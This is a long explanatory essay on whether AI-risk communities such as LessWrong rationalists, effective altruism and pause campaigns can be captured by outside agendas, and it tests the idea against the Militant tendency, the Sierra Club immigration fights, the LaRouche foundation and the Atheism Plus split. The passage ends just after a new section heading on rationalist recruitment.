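# Whether communities focused on AI risk can be captured by other political or ideological agendas

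## What are these communities, and what would count as capture?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. People might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. *Effective altruism in depth* compares humanity's position in that case to that of chimpanzees, which have little control over their future. Alternatively, the systems might obey people but give a tiny elite extreme power. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That dispute is separate from the question of capture, which is whether a group still works on what it promised to or has ended up working for somebody else, regardless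 of whether it is right about AI.

The AI risk communities are overlapping networks of researchers, forums, charities and campaign groups that work on risks from AI. They differ in their founders' aims and in who funds them, so an accusation that is accurate for one may not apply to another, though critics often treat them as a single movement.

### Who the communities are

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in March 2009 to improve human reasoning. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists the community's interests as cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology (the use of probability theory to weigh evidence), and names Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander as the main influences. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, activity on the site had shrunk to a fraction of its peak by 2015.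 A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. The community has no membership roll and holds no elections. Anyone can take part as much as they like by reading and posting, but a small staff runs the website.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea, and *Effective altruism in depth* says tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply it. AI is one of its causes, alongside malaria nets, pandemics and factory farming, but the movement is a main source of money and recruits for AI safety. Its best-known donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through the foundation Coefficient Giving.

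Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and test them for dangerous behaviour. In 2025 roughly 600 people did this full-time at organisations devoted to safety, and about 500 more worked at such organisations on policy and advocacy. The two groups together had about 400 people in 2022. These rough estimates leave out academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety. Some researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which build the most advanced systems, and so are paid by the companies whose products they study. Others work at universities, government institutes and independent nonprofits, where this conflict of interest is weaker or absent.

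Until 2023, most of this work happened out of public view. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May, and ControlAI started in Britain the same year. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, started in California in 2024. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, contrasts these public campaigns with the older "inside game", in which people worried about AI took jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks and argued for caution from there.

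People and money move between all of these communities. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, creating a pipeline of talent into AI companies, academia, think tanks and the US government. Moskovitz and another large donor, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish left a security job at Anthropic in 2022, started the nonprofit Palisade Research and now advises video makers on how to talk about extinction. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers group that came out of effective altruism, points readers who cannot change jobs towards public pressure on politicians. The money is spread less evenly than the people. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), Vael Gates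 calls the grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, though Gates once founded such a group and was appealing for donations.

People and money move between organisations in the field so often that many of them share a donor or a former employee. Someone alleging capture can therefore find a connection between almost any two of them, but such a connection proves very little.

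### What capture is, and what it is not

Capture is a lasting change after which a group's people, money or name serve an aim other than the one its founders set or the one it declares to its members. The best model for testing such a claim comes from the study of government regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers allege capture far more often than they show it. They define regulatory capture as repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

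For a community, the declared purpose takes the place of the public interest in the definition of capture. The definition still requires intent, and this is its most important requirement because somebody gains from nearly everything a group does. For instance, political committees with Silicon Valley backing accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. It might, but Anthropic could gain whether the advocates were serving the company or simply wanted the regulation, so we can't tell from the gain which is true.

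Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict rule may miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. This drawback is greater in private networks. A regulator leaves a record of hearings and published rules, while a few friends who run a forum may leave only some deleted messages. Missing proof of intent is therefore weaker evidence of innocence in a private network.

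Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. A charity that gives a tenth of its staff's time to a donor's pet project is weakly captured in the same sense, because it is still worth keeping open.

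Five other things can be mistaken for capture. One is entryism, in which a group of people join an organisation in a coordinated way to change its direction from within. Entryism can fail, since existing members may vote the entrants down or expel them, or the entrants may come to like the organisation as it is. Proof of entryism therefore shows that people attempted capture, but not that they succeeded.

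Goal drift is a gradual change in a group's aims that no outside group planned. In 2025 the researcher Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, warned that a mass movement on AI safety was "likely to be captured by reductive overtones". Although he uses the word "captured", he is describing drift. Drift and planned takeovers need different remedies. Katja Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell whose members all endorse one statement, that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency, partly to keep the message from drifting. This might well work against drift, but it would do little against an organised bloc that was willing to sign the statement.

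In an open coalition, groups with different aims openly work together on a point they share. For example, the technology institute of the American union federation AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. A reader of the list can see the different aims of the groups involved. A front organisation, by contrast, presents one purpose to the public while another group controls it for a different purpose.

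A group may also change its mind because somebody gave it good reasons. *Effective altruism in depth* says the movement's focus "could easily change" because it is defined by a set of principles rather than its current projects. A shift of money from malaria to AI is not evidence of capture by itself, but it would start to be if the arguments appeared only after the money had moved, or if the people who disputed them lost their posts.

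Mere association with disreputable people is the weakest ground for claiming capture, because an open forum or a large party will have some disreputable people in it. Carpenter and Moss imagine neighbours who hear a father and son quarrel bitterly a few days before somebody murders the father. The quarrel gives the police a reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him.

### The four tests

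An outsider can apply these distinctions by checking who controls the group, who funds it, what it does with its resources, and what newcomers learn before they commit.

The people who control a group are those who can appoint and remove others and decide what is published in the group's name. It is evidence of capture if people with a shared outside loyalty come to hold these powers and decisions then change to suit that loyalty, over the objections of longer-standing members. The case for capture is weaker if such people hold seats but keep being overruled, or if the membership can still remove them. In a community without elections, the positions to watch are less prominent ones, such as forum moderator or holder of the mailing list password.

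The model case of capture through money comes from the American civil rights movement. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that funders of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People used their financial leverage in the early twentieth century to move its agenda from racial violence to education, and calls this "movement capture". A group that depends on one large donor could be exploited, but it is captured only when it drops or takes up work because the donor wants it to. If a group keeps publishing things its donor dislikes and still keeps its grant, that is about the strongest evidence it can give that the donor hasn't captured it.

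Output means staff hours, grants, publications and lobbying, and it should be compared with output from before the alleged takeover. A lasting shift towards the other aim is evidence of capture, while a budget that still follows the declared purpose is strong evidence against it, whatever the leaders think in private. Output cannot show who caused a shift. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 theory of regulation launched much of the modern work on capture, held that scholars should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reject that standard as too casual.

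Disclosure concerns what people know before they give a group their time, savings or career. LessWrong's welcome page says the team behind the site is "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good". Anyone who reads the page now can learn this, but that doesn't show whether readers in 2009 could have known it. Evidence of capture would be an aim that members discover only after they have quit a job or moved to another city, or a public account of the group's aims that differs from the one given to an inner circle.

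A convincing case that a community has been captured must show that its output changed and that control or money explains the change. What was disclosed about that control or money then establishes how far the members knowingly went along.

In an invented example, fifteen people meet weekly in a university library to discuss AI risk, with a small grant from an effective altruist charity. The two founders graduate, and the three organisers who replace them all belong to a campaign against a new airport runway. By spring, six of the ten sessions have been about aviation, the mailing list has carried calls to protest at the airport, and the grant has paid for a coach to get there, while the posters still advertise a reading group on AI. If the three agreed beforehand to take over the group for this purpose, it has failed every test and been captured, though the capture was small and did little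 harm.

Changing a single fact in this example would change the verdict. If the members had thrown the organisers out at Christmas, it would have been failed entryism. If nobody had planned anything, and three people who cared about aviation had simply kept choosing readings they liked, the group would have drifted. If the organisers had argued in an open meeting that runways matter more than AI, won the vote, changed the posters and returned the grant, the group would have changed its mind. A joint evening with the runway campaign, under both names, would have been a coalition. And if the three had run ten good sessions on AI, there would have been no capture, whoever their friends were.

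### When is a cause unrelated?

The runway example is easy because hardly anyone thinks that airports bear on AI risk. If the example involved a data centre instead, the members might well disagree about whether the group had moved away from AI risk.

Many people in these communities set out to get AI companies regulated, which is a political goal. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay that appeared on LessWrong in July 2026, states that "AI safety is politics". It calls licensing, treaties and rules on computing power "load-bearing" because the cause cannot do without them. It calls opinions on immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco "hobby politics" and argues that they damage the whole movement's credibility, much as an astronomer who had found an asteroid on course for Earth would lose credibility by constantly posting about zoning. The danger is issue bundling,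 which means tying a cause to unrelated positions so that people accept or reject them all together. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, goes further and argues that an extra unit of effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. On that view, a research group that turns to lobbying is still pursuing the same cause by a different method.

The division works well for housing, but it breaks down where members disagree about what makes AI dangerous. One reply to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that many people in the movement see the supposedly separate causes as the same thing, or see one as the "root cause" of the rest. Another commenter expects AI to kill everyone by way of dictatorship, and concludes that the movement should worry more about power and shift to the left. For that person, defending democracy is essential to AI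 safety. *Why we can’t align AI until we align ourselves* attributes much of the trouble to market logic and inequality, which would make criticism of capitalism part of safety work. On war, the July essay counts treaties with rival powers as essential and "unrelated" geopolitics as a distraction, but someone who thinks rivalry between states drives the race to build AI will consider nearly all geopolitics related.

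Public campaigns already mix these aims. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union, calls for a temporary pause on dangerous AI, stronger data protection, and AI that serves human flourishing "rather than for investor profit". In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* page describes the problem as "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and calls for citizens' assemblies with binding powers. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people joining its London march on 5 December 2026 to pick a bloc, with options including climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union. The climate bloc has not diverted the group from its original concerns, since its founders say they worried about industries, communities and the environment from the start, though someone who fears only extinction will see separate causes bundled together.

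The fair standard, then, is each group's own published purpose, provided it is specific enough that someone could tell if the group departed from it. PauseAI US welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, so long as they agree with its proposed solutions, its organising director Felix de Simone told Transformer. A socialist and a conservative can both join on those terms without the group adopting either one's wider programme. Team Human is a campaign led by popular online video makers, and people who sign its *#TeamHuman* pledge endorse a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Anyone who used their names to campaign against capitalism would be claiming support the signatories never gave, even if capitalism turned out to be the root of the danger.

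## How have other movements been taken over or diverted?

Political parties, membership clubs and charities keep better records of their internal disputes than online communities do, because they hold ballots, take minutes and sometimes end up in court. Their histories are a good place to learn how a group comes to serve someone else's aim.

The classic theory of how movements are taken over comes from *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), a study of Communist parties that the sociologist Philip Selznick wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Selznick calls an organisation a weapon when a small elite uses it to gain power by means that the rules of the setting do not allow. Most parties ask members for a vote and perhaps a few evenings a year, but the parties he studied took over members' friendships, reading and spare time, until the leadership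 could send them into a trade union or a tenants' league and count on their obedience there. Agents inside a respectable organisation gave the party access to people who would never come to its own meetings, and let it use a name those people trusted.

In Selznick's account, persuasion matters less than one might expect. A few disciplined people can run an organization whose other members are busy or bored, by taking the dull posts and staying until the end of meetings. But Selznick was writing about Leninists at the height of the Cold War, and applying his theory to every keen volunteer would mistake ordinary members for infiltrators. Infiltrators answer to someone outside the organization and act in ways its rules forbid.

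### Organised entry: Militant in the Labour Party

Militant fitted this description for most of its life. In 1957 about 40 Trotskyists, revolutionary socialists in the tradition of Leon Trotsky, organised themselves inside Britain's Labour Party as the Revolutionary Socialist League. In October 1964 they launched a newspaper, *Militant*, whose first editorial set out a plan to bring Marxism to the labour movement and its young people. The newspaper also gave them cover, because Labour's constitution barred groups with their own programme and propaganda but left members free to read and sell a paper. Contributors identified themselves by their local Labour branch but kept using the League's name among themselves for several years.

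Militant claimed 100 members in 1965, 1,621 in 1979 and 4,300 in 1982. Michael Crick, a journalist who wrote a history of the group, found a figure of just over 8,100 for 1986 in internal records but warned that it might be inflated. Labour had roughly 300,000 individual members in those years, so Militant's membership was never more than about 3 per cent of that. The group made up for its small membership with full-time staff. Peter Taaffe, its general secretary, told a Labour inquiry that it had an editorial board of five and another 64 people working full-time.

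Militant first took over Labour's youth section, the Labour Party Young Socialists, where its supporters won a clear majority on the national committee by 1972. In 1976 Labour gave the paid job of national youth officer to a Militant supporter, Andy Bevan, on the casting vote of the party's general secretary. Militant made a larger gain in Liverpool, where the city's Labour Party adopted its policies in 1982 and won control of the council in May 1983. In June 1985 the council passed an illegal budget that spent more than its income, hoping to force money out of Margaret Thatcher's government. By September it was running out of cash for wages and sent redundancy notices to its 30,000 staff, a tactic that Taaffe himself later considered a great error. The courts eventually surcharged 47 councillors and banned them from office.

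Labour was slow to respond. Its national agent, Reg Underhill, reported on Militant's methods in November 1975, and the party's National Executive Committee voted 16 to 12 to do nothing. Many on the committee remembered earlier purges of the left and did not want another. A new inquiry, which reported in June 1982, objected to Militant's organisation rather than its beliefs. It found that Militant was a centrally controlled body with its own programme, which the party constitution forbade. Crick pointed out that several other factions broke the same clause and that Militant's offence was to break it so effectively. The committee banned the group in December 1982 and expelled its five editors in February 1983.

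At the party conference that autumn, two-thirds of the delegates from local parties opposed the expulsions, but the trade unions, which cast their votes in blocks of hundreds of thousands, upheld them by about 5.2 million to 1.6 million. One of the five, Lynn Walsh, told the conference that "Militant is not an organisation", although it had 64 full-time staff. Labour suspended the Liverpool party in November 1985. It also closed the youth section and, by Militant's count, had expelled 219 members by August 1991. In July 1991 Militant's national board voted 46 to 3 to work openly outside the party. Its candidate in a Liverpool by-election that month, standing without the Labour name, won 2,613 votes, or 6.5 per cent.

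That result is a fair measure of how much the Labour name had helped. Militant captured Labour's youth section and, for about four years, its Liverpool party, although the city's voters knew the council's programme and elected it anyway. It never came close to controlling the national party, and people overestimated its reach. When a local party in London dropped the cabinet minister Reg Prentice as its candidate in 1975, the prime minister, Harold Wilson, blamed small and unrepresentative groups. The journalist Andy McSmith later called it "manifestly untrue" that Militant had caused Prentice's troubles, since it had only a small presence there, though Bevan did play a part.

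### Elections in which few people vote

Militant needed years of meetings to win its offices. An organisation with a large, mostly inactive membership that elects its leaders by post looks much easier to take over.

Suppose that a bloc makes up a share b of the members and that all of it votes, while everyone else votes at a rate t. The bloc's share of the votes is then

b / (b + (1 − b)t)

If a bloc makes up 5 per cent of the members and all of it votes, while only one in ten of the other members does, the bloc casts 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34 per cent, of the votes. It has a majority when b > (1 − b)t, or b > t / (1 + t), where b is the bloc's share of the members and t is the turnout among the others. The bloc needs more than about 9 per cent of the members if that turnout is 10 per cent, and more than a third if it is 50 per cent.

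The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded in 1892, opened its board elections to new members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue?* (2004) reports that anyone who paid $25 before the deadline could vote, and anyone with 360 members' signatures could stand for the 15-seat board, however recently they had joined. Only 8.7 per cent of members voted in 2003. At Greenpeace, by contrast, the board was chosen by 66 voting members, each with at least six years' involvement.

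The fight over the Sierra Club began with a disagreement about its purpose. The club had long favoured a stable American population, and in 1996 its board decided to stay neutral on immigration. A group of members called Sierrans for U.S. Population Stabilization, or SUSPS, answered that the population could not stabilise unless immigration fell. They collected more than 1,200 signatures and forced a ballot in 1998. Neutrality won by 60.1 per cent to 39.2 per cent, on a turnout of 15 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration*. The biologist E.O. Wilson and Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day, both established figures in the environmental movement, supported the losing side. *The Sierra Club and Immigration Policy* (2016) argues that the restrictionists failed to distinguish themselves from groups with much broader plans to cut immigration,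 and that their opponents failed to acknowledge how much immigration added to population growth.

Some people outside the Sierra Club had considered taking it over. In 1986 John Tanton, an organiser of the American anti-immigration movement, named it in private memos as a potential target, according to *A 'Takeover' Timeline* from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that tracks extremists. The SPLC's magazine explains the attraction much as Selznick would have: a respected liberal group could argue for restriction in ways that might draw accusations of racism if others did so. The memos show that the idea existed, but not that the members who organised ten years later were acting on it. The SPLC was also involved in the dispute, since its co-founder Morris Dees stood in the club's 2004 election to warn voters.

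After 1998 the restrictionists began seeking seats on the club's board. Robert Cox, a former club president who led the opposition to them, gives the fullest account in SPLC's *Former Sierra Club Director Discusses Hostile Takeover Attempt by Anti-Immigrant Activists*. Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer and a leader of SUSPS, had run on immigration and lost. In 2002 he ran again with a statement about conservation funding and university campuses that mentioned population but not immigration, and he won. In 2003 SUSPS backed three more candidates who wrote about conservation in the same way. Two of them won, Doug LaFollette and Paul Watson, who led a group known for ramming whaling ships. Zuckerman repeatedly proposed that the board end the club's neutrality on immigration, and lost each time.

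Five of the 15 seats on the Sierra Club's board were up for election in 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future* reported that January that the insurgents, who already held three seats, would gain a majority and control of a $95 million annual budget if they won all five. (The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the budget at $81 million.) Their best-known candidate was Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Anti-immigration groups, including some white supremacists, urged their supporters to join the club and vote. Watson had told an animal rights audience that because only 8 per cent of members voted, a few hundred or a few thousand new members could change the club's whole agenda. When club leaders asked him at the annual meeting whether he meant to take over the club, he said yes and called it democracy at work.

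Watson was too optimistic about the numbers. If 8 per cent of the other members vote, a bloc that votes in full needs 7.4 per cent of the membership for a majority, or about 55,000 people in a club of 750,000. Winning seats takes fewer, because votes are spread across many candidates, but a few hundred would have made no difference. The club's president, Larry Fahn, estimated that outside campaigns had brought in about 8,000 extra members before the deadline. If all of them had voted for the insurgents, they would have cast about 11 per cent of the votes at the previous year's turnout. Even that estimate is uncertain, since The Nation's *Sierra Club Votes for its Future* quotes Fahn as saying that the club could not attribute the rise to anything, because it had been recruiting by post at the time.

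So recruits had not won the first three seats, and they were unlikely to win the next five. The earlier success came from appealing to ordinary members who knew little about the candidates, and it depended on those members not hearing about immigration. In January 2004 they heard a great deal about it. Thirteen former presidents signed a letter of warning, members formed a group called Groundswell Sierra to oppose the slate, the liberal campaign network MoveOn joined the opposition, and the board sent an urgent notice about outside groups with the ballot. The Vindicator's *Anti-immigrant candidates fail to win board seats* reported that turnout rose to 171,616 of 757,058 members, or nearly 23 per cent. At that turnout, 8,000 recruits would cast less than 5 per cent of the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Migrant Slate Rejected by Sierra Club* (2004) reported that Lamm received 13,090 votes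 and each of the five winners more than 110,000. The following year members again rejected lower immigration, by 102,455 votes to 18,998, according to the Sun Journal.

High turnout alone would not have been enough, because it helps incumbents only if the people who don't usually vote agree with them. The 1998 result suggested that most did. The challengers' cause did better in 2001, when the wording was milder and fewer people were paying attention. The Las Vegas Sun's *Sierra Club votes down proposal on population control* reported that a measure urging limits on US population growth lost by only 54 per cent to 46 per cent, with under a tenth of members voting.

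The defence also seems to have wrongly implicated some people. Karyn Strickler, an independent candidate who wanted the club to remain neutral on immigration, complained in CounterPunch (2004) that the warnings smeared every candidate who had reached the ballot by petition. A hemp campaigner she knew had posted her candidacy on his websites, and the club's notice then listed his site among the outside groups. Another candidate, Roy van de Hoek, said he had never taken a position on immigration and that SUSPS members had merely offered to collect signatures for him. The former presidents had also asked the board to use staff, mailing lists and publications against the insurgents, although the club had always barred staff from taking part in its elections. Strickler did concede that there was a real push to put restrictionists on the board.

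### A change of direction from the top

The victory did not keep the club neutral on immigration. Members had voted twice to stay out of the issue, but in 2013, eight years after the second vote, their elected board endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, a position opposite to that of SUSPS.

In November 2025 the New York Times argued that the Sierra Club's leaders had wrecked the organisation by taking up racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights during Donald Trump's first term. The opening of the article, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, reported that the club had lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, had laid off staff three times since 2022 and was trying to close a projected deficit of $40 million. *What the Hell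 Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accepted the account and judged that the club "appears to have destroyed itself".

The club disputes both the figures and the explanation. Its executive director, Blackford (2025), replied in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, and that 2019 was an artificial peak because of a fundraising campaign whose gifts covered several years. She put the current total at 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists, and said the club had changed how it counts them. She also denied that 108 staff had ever worked only on equity. In her view, a broad movement wins more environmental victories than a narrow one.

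Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, offers other causes. David Karpf, a political scientist, won one of the five seats in 2004 and rejoined the board in 2024. He blames Trump's second victory, which he thinks would have left climate groups in trouble whatever they had done, and the pandemic, which eroded the trust that a volunteer organisation depends on. He writes that the disputes the newspaper described were mostly about pay, complaints procedures and a blog post, and that the club never stopped campaigning on climate. He adds that environmentalists have always argued over their movement's boundaries. In the 1960s a director dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book on pesticides helped start the modern movement, as a distraction from protecting wilderness.

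Blackford and Karpf both have a position to defend, but they are right that a fall in numbers after a change of programme does not show that the change caused the fall. The club had also been through a bitter fight over its previous executive director, Ben Jealous, whom the board dismissed in August 2025 after staff and volunteers had passed votes of no confidence. The evidence does not point to capture either, because the club's own leaders broadened the programme and did it in public. If the critics are right, issue bundling damaged the club, and the members who had voted down an organised slate in 2004 were given no ballot on immigrant rights.

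### A front from the beginning

Lyndon LaRouche was an American political organiser who started on the far left, built a movement around his own theories and ran repeatedly for president. In 1974 he co-founded the Fusion Energy Foundation, a New York nonprofit that promoted nuclear power and fusion research. LaRouche sat on its three-member board, and people from his movement filled its management posts.

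Much of the foundation's work was genuine. Its magazine, *Fusion*, claimed 80,000 subscribers by 1980, and its staff carried information between researchers whose work was secret. John Clarke, a fusion scientist, said the field owed it a "debt of gratitude". Physicists and company executives joined its advisory board, many of them unaware of its link to LaRouche's party. They gave the foundation the legitimacy that Selznick describes, and some of them regretted it once LaRouche's politics began to take up much of its journals. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a commission that the foundation had set up concluded that saboteurs must have caused it, though one member told reporters who asked for evidence that he had none.

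Subscribers also supplied money. The foundation reported revenue of $3.5 million in 1981, and a spokesperson said in 1983 that it had no financial link to LaRouche's campaigns. Steven Bardwell, a physicist and one of its directors, resigned in 1984 and complained that subscription money was going to other LaRouche organisations. Bardwell said LaRouche told him that his sense of duty to the subscribers was "misplaced", since they had paid to support LaRouche and his ideas "whether or not they knew it". A 79-year-old retired steel executive gave or lent $2.6 million over 14 months, most of it to the foundation. He said that he did not support LaRouche's campaigns and had paid because of the constant telephone calls. Prosecutors alleged that the foundation and other LaRouche organisations had improperly billed about 1,000 credit card holders.

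Federal prosecutors forced the foundation into bankruptcy in 1986 to collect fines for contempt of court. A bankruptcy court later found the government had acted in bad faith, so the closure is weak evidence about the foundation. Bardwell's account is stronger evidence because he was an insider and gave up his post over what he described. In 1988 courts convicted key members of the foundation's staff.

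The same people controlled the Fusion Energy Foundation from its first day, so it had no earlier independence to lose. LaRouche instead captured its supporters' money and reputations. Because there was no takeover, observers could not have spotted the problem by looking for a change in the foundation's work, much of which fit its name. The warning signs were who sat on the board, which anyone could have looked up, and where the money went, which outsiders learned only when insiders talked.

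### Splitting over added politics

The atheist and sceptic movement of the 2000s grew out of bestsellers such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* (2006). It had no central organisation to take over. Its members met on blogs and at conferences, where they argued against religion and pseudoscience. They agreed on little else, but for some years this caused few problems.

In June 2011 Rebecca Watson, who ran the blog Skepchick, said in a video that a man had followed her into a hotel lift at four in the morning after a conference in Dublin and invited her to his room. She advised men not to do that. Dawkins replied with a sarcastic comment addressed to an imaginary Muslim woman, implying that Western women had nothing to complain about. He apologised three years later. By then the exchange had become an argument about whether the movement had a problem with sexism, and many of the women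 who said it did had faced long campaigns of abuse.

In August 2012 the blogger Jen McCreight proposed a new wave of atheism that would also care about social justice, support women's rights, and oppose racism and homophobia. Discussion on her blog produced the name "Atheism Plus". The historian Richard Carrier, who blogged on the same network, called on atheists to say publicly which side they were on. McCreight stopped blogging within weeks, citing harassment. The network had already expelled Phil Mason, a popular video maker, for attacking its concern with harassment at conferences. He went on to make videos against feminism for an audience that had first come for his arguments against creationism. Within a few years hardly anyone used the name Atheism Plus.

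Supporters of the project thought it was relevant to the movement's existing goals. They argued that women were staying away from meetings, so a movement that wanted to grow had to deal with the reasons. They also thought that people who prized evidence should apply it to claims about race and sex as well as claims about miracles. Their opponents replied that atheism is the absence of belief in gods and commits nobody to any politics. A conference can adopt rules against harassment without settling that dispute, but the demand to choose a side turned a disagreement about conduct into a test of membership.

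It is debatable whether this was capture. McCreight and her allies published their aims from the start and took no offices, and most atheist organisations never adopted the label. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Atheism: The Godlessness That Failed* (2019) that many of the movement's members had wanted an account of what was wrong with the world, and that they stopped criticising religion once they found a better one in social justice. On that reading, the members changed their minds and were not taken over by outsiders. The cause itself did not obviously suffer, since the share of American adults with no religion rose from 16 per cent in 2007 to 29 per cent in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. But the movement lost its ability to act together, and atheists who cared only about religion had fewer places to go.

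### Who leaves and who arrives

A group's character can also change without anyone planning it or changing their mind, because different people leave and join. Yudkowsky described one such effect in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). When a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, the members with the most doubts leave first, so those who remain are more committed on average than the group was before. The title refers to the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

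When moderates leave a group, its average view becomes more extreme, which can drive out more moderates. Suppose ten members hold views from 1, the most moderate, to 10, the most extreme, and each leaves if the group's average is more than three points above their own view. The average starts at 5.5, so members 1 and 2 leave. That raises the average to 6.5, so member 3 leaves. The average is then 7, and the remaining seven members stay. The average has risen by 1.5 points although nobody has changed their mind. This example assumes that extreme members will stay in a group milder than they are, which is often true because moderates have other places to go. If extreme members leave too, the group shrinks from both ends and its average stays in the middle.

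Yudkowsky concluded that a group should be slow to expel dissenters, since each departure shifts the group's average opinion and makes someone else the odd one out. Scott Alexander's *Neutral vs. Conservative* (2017) describes the opposite danger. If most places persecute witches, he wrote, a new town that promises never to hunt them will attract "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". His example was Voat, a discussion site like Reddit but with fewer rules, which filled up with people Reddit had banned.

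The effect occurs because people expelled from one site have more reason to join another than people who are merely curious. Imagine a site with a million users that expels 1 per cent of them. If half of those 10,000 people move to a more tolerant site, and one in a thousand of the other 990,000 tries it out of curiosity, the tolerant site gains 5,000 expelled users and 990 others. The expelled then make up about 83 per cent of the newcomers, even though the tolerant site did nothing to invite them and its founders may be sincere about open debate. The argument is weaker for a place that people join for some other reason, such as an interest in probability or AI, because then most newcomers are not looking for refuge. It also applies only to opinions that other places punish. Critics of the rationalist community make a version of this argument about neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement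 of bloggers.

The two effects can reinforce each other. As expelled people arrive, moderates find the place less pleasant and leave, which makes it more attractive to the next arrivals. Yudkowsky's advice to tolerate dissenters is therefore in tension with Alexander's warning about total tolerance, and neither writer gives a rule for how much to tolerate.

### Without votes or offices

These mechanisms depend on different features of the group. Organised entry requires offices worth holding, such as the council seats and youth section that Militant controlled. The plan for the Sierra Club also required a voting membership. A forum like LessWrong holds no elections, so new users cannot appoint a moderator however many of them join, and neither method would work unless the people who run the site handed over control.

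The same arrangement removes the defences that worked for Labour and the Sierra Club. Labour could enforce a clause in its constitution, and the Sierra Club's former presidents could appeal to its 757,000 members. A forum's users cannot vote out its owners. Anyone who wanted to capture a forum would concentrate on the few people who hold the domain name, the server and the bank account, and if those people changed their aims, the users could only leave. Setting up a front takes even less, because the founder appoints the board and needs only a good name and a way to take payments. People can cause a split like the one among atheists without holding any office, if enough of them insist that everyone else choose a side.

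In a community that exists mostly as text, writing can give members some of the influence that votes give them elsewhere. Suppose that 3 per cent of members each write ten times as much as each of the others. They produce 30 units of text for every 97 from everyone else, or about 24 per cent of the total. A newcomer who reads at random will find their views in about a quarter of the text, and may well assume that a quarter of the members hold them. To produce half of the text, the same 3 per cent would each have to write about 32 times as much as each of the others, which is not unusual on the internet. The formula for low-turnout elections also applies to the votes that move posts up or down the page. If 5 per cent of readers vote on every post and the rest vote on one in ten, the 5 per cent cast about a third of the votes.

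This kind of prominence lets prolific writers affect who feels at home in the group, which over several years may matter more than formal control. They still cannot spend the group's money or sign letters in its name, and a moderator can stop them in an afternoon.

Some AI risk communities do hold elections. Many of the small ones are university societies with a committee and an annual meeting. If a society has 40 people on its mailing list and one in ten normally turns up, four friends who always come can expect to outvote the other 36.

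## Did the rationality movement recruit for AI risk under another name?

Here the suspected agenda is AI risk itself. Someone might have taken a course in clear thinking in 2014, or pledged a tenth of their income to the global poor, and found a few years later that the organizers mostly wanted help with AI. As with LaRouche's foundation, this could happen without a takeover, so the relevant evidence is what the founders told newcomers and when.

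### The essay of 2009

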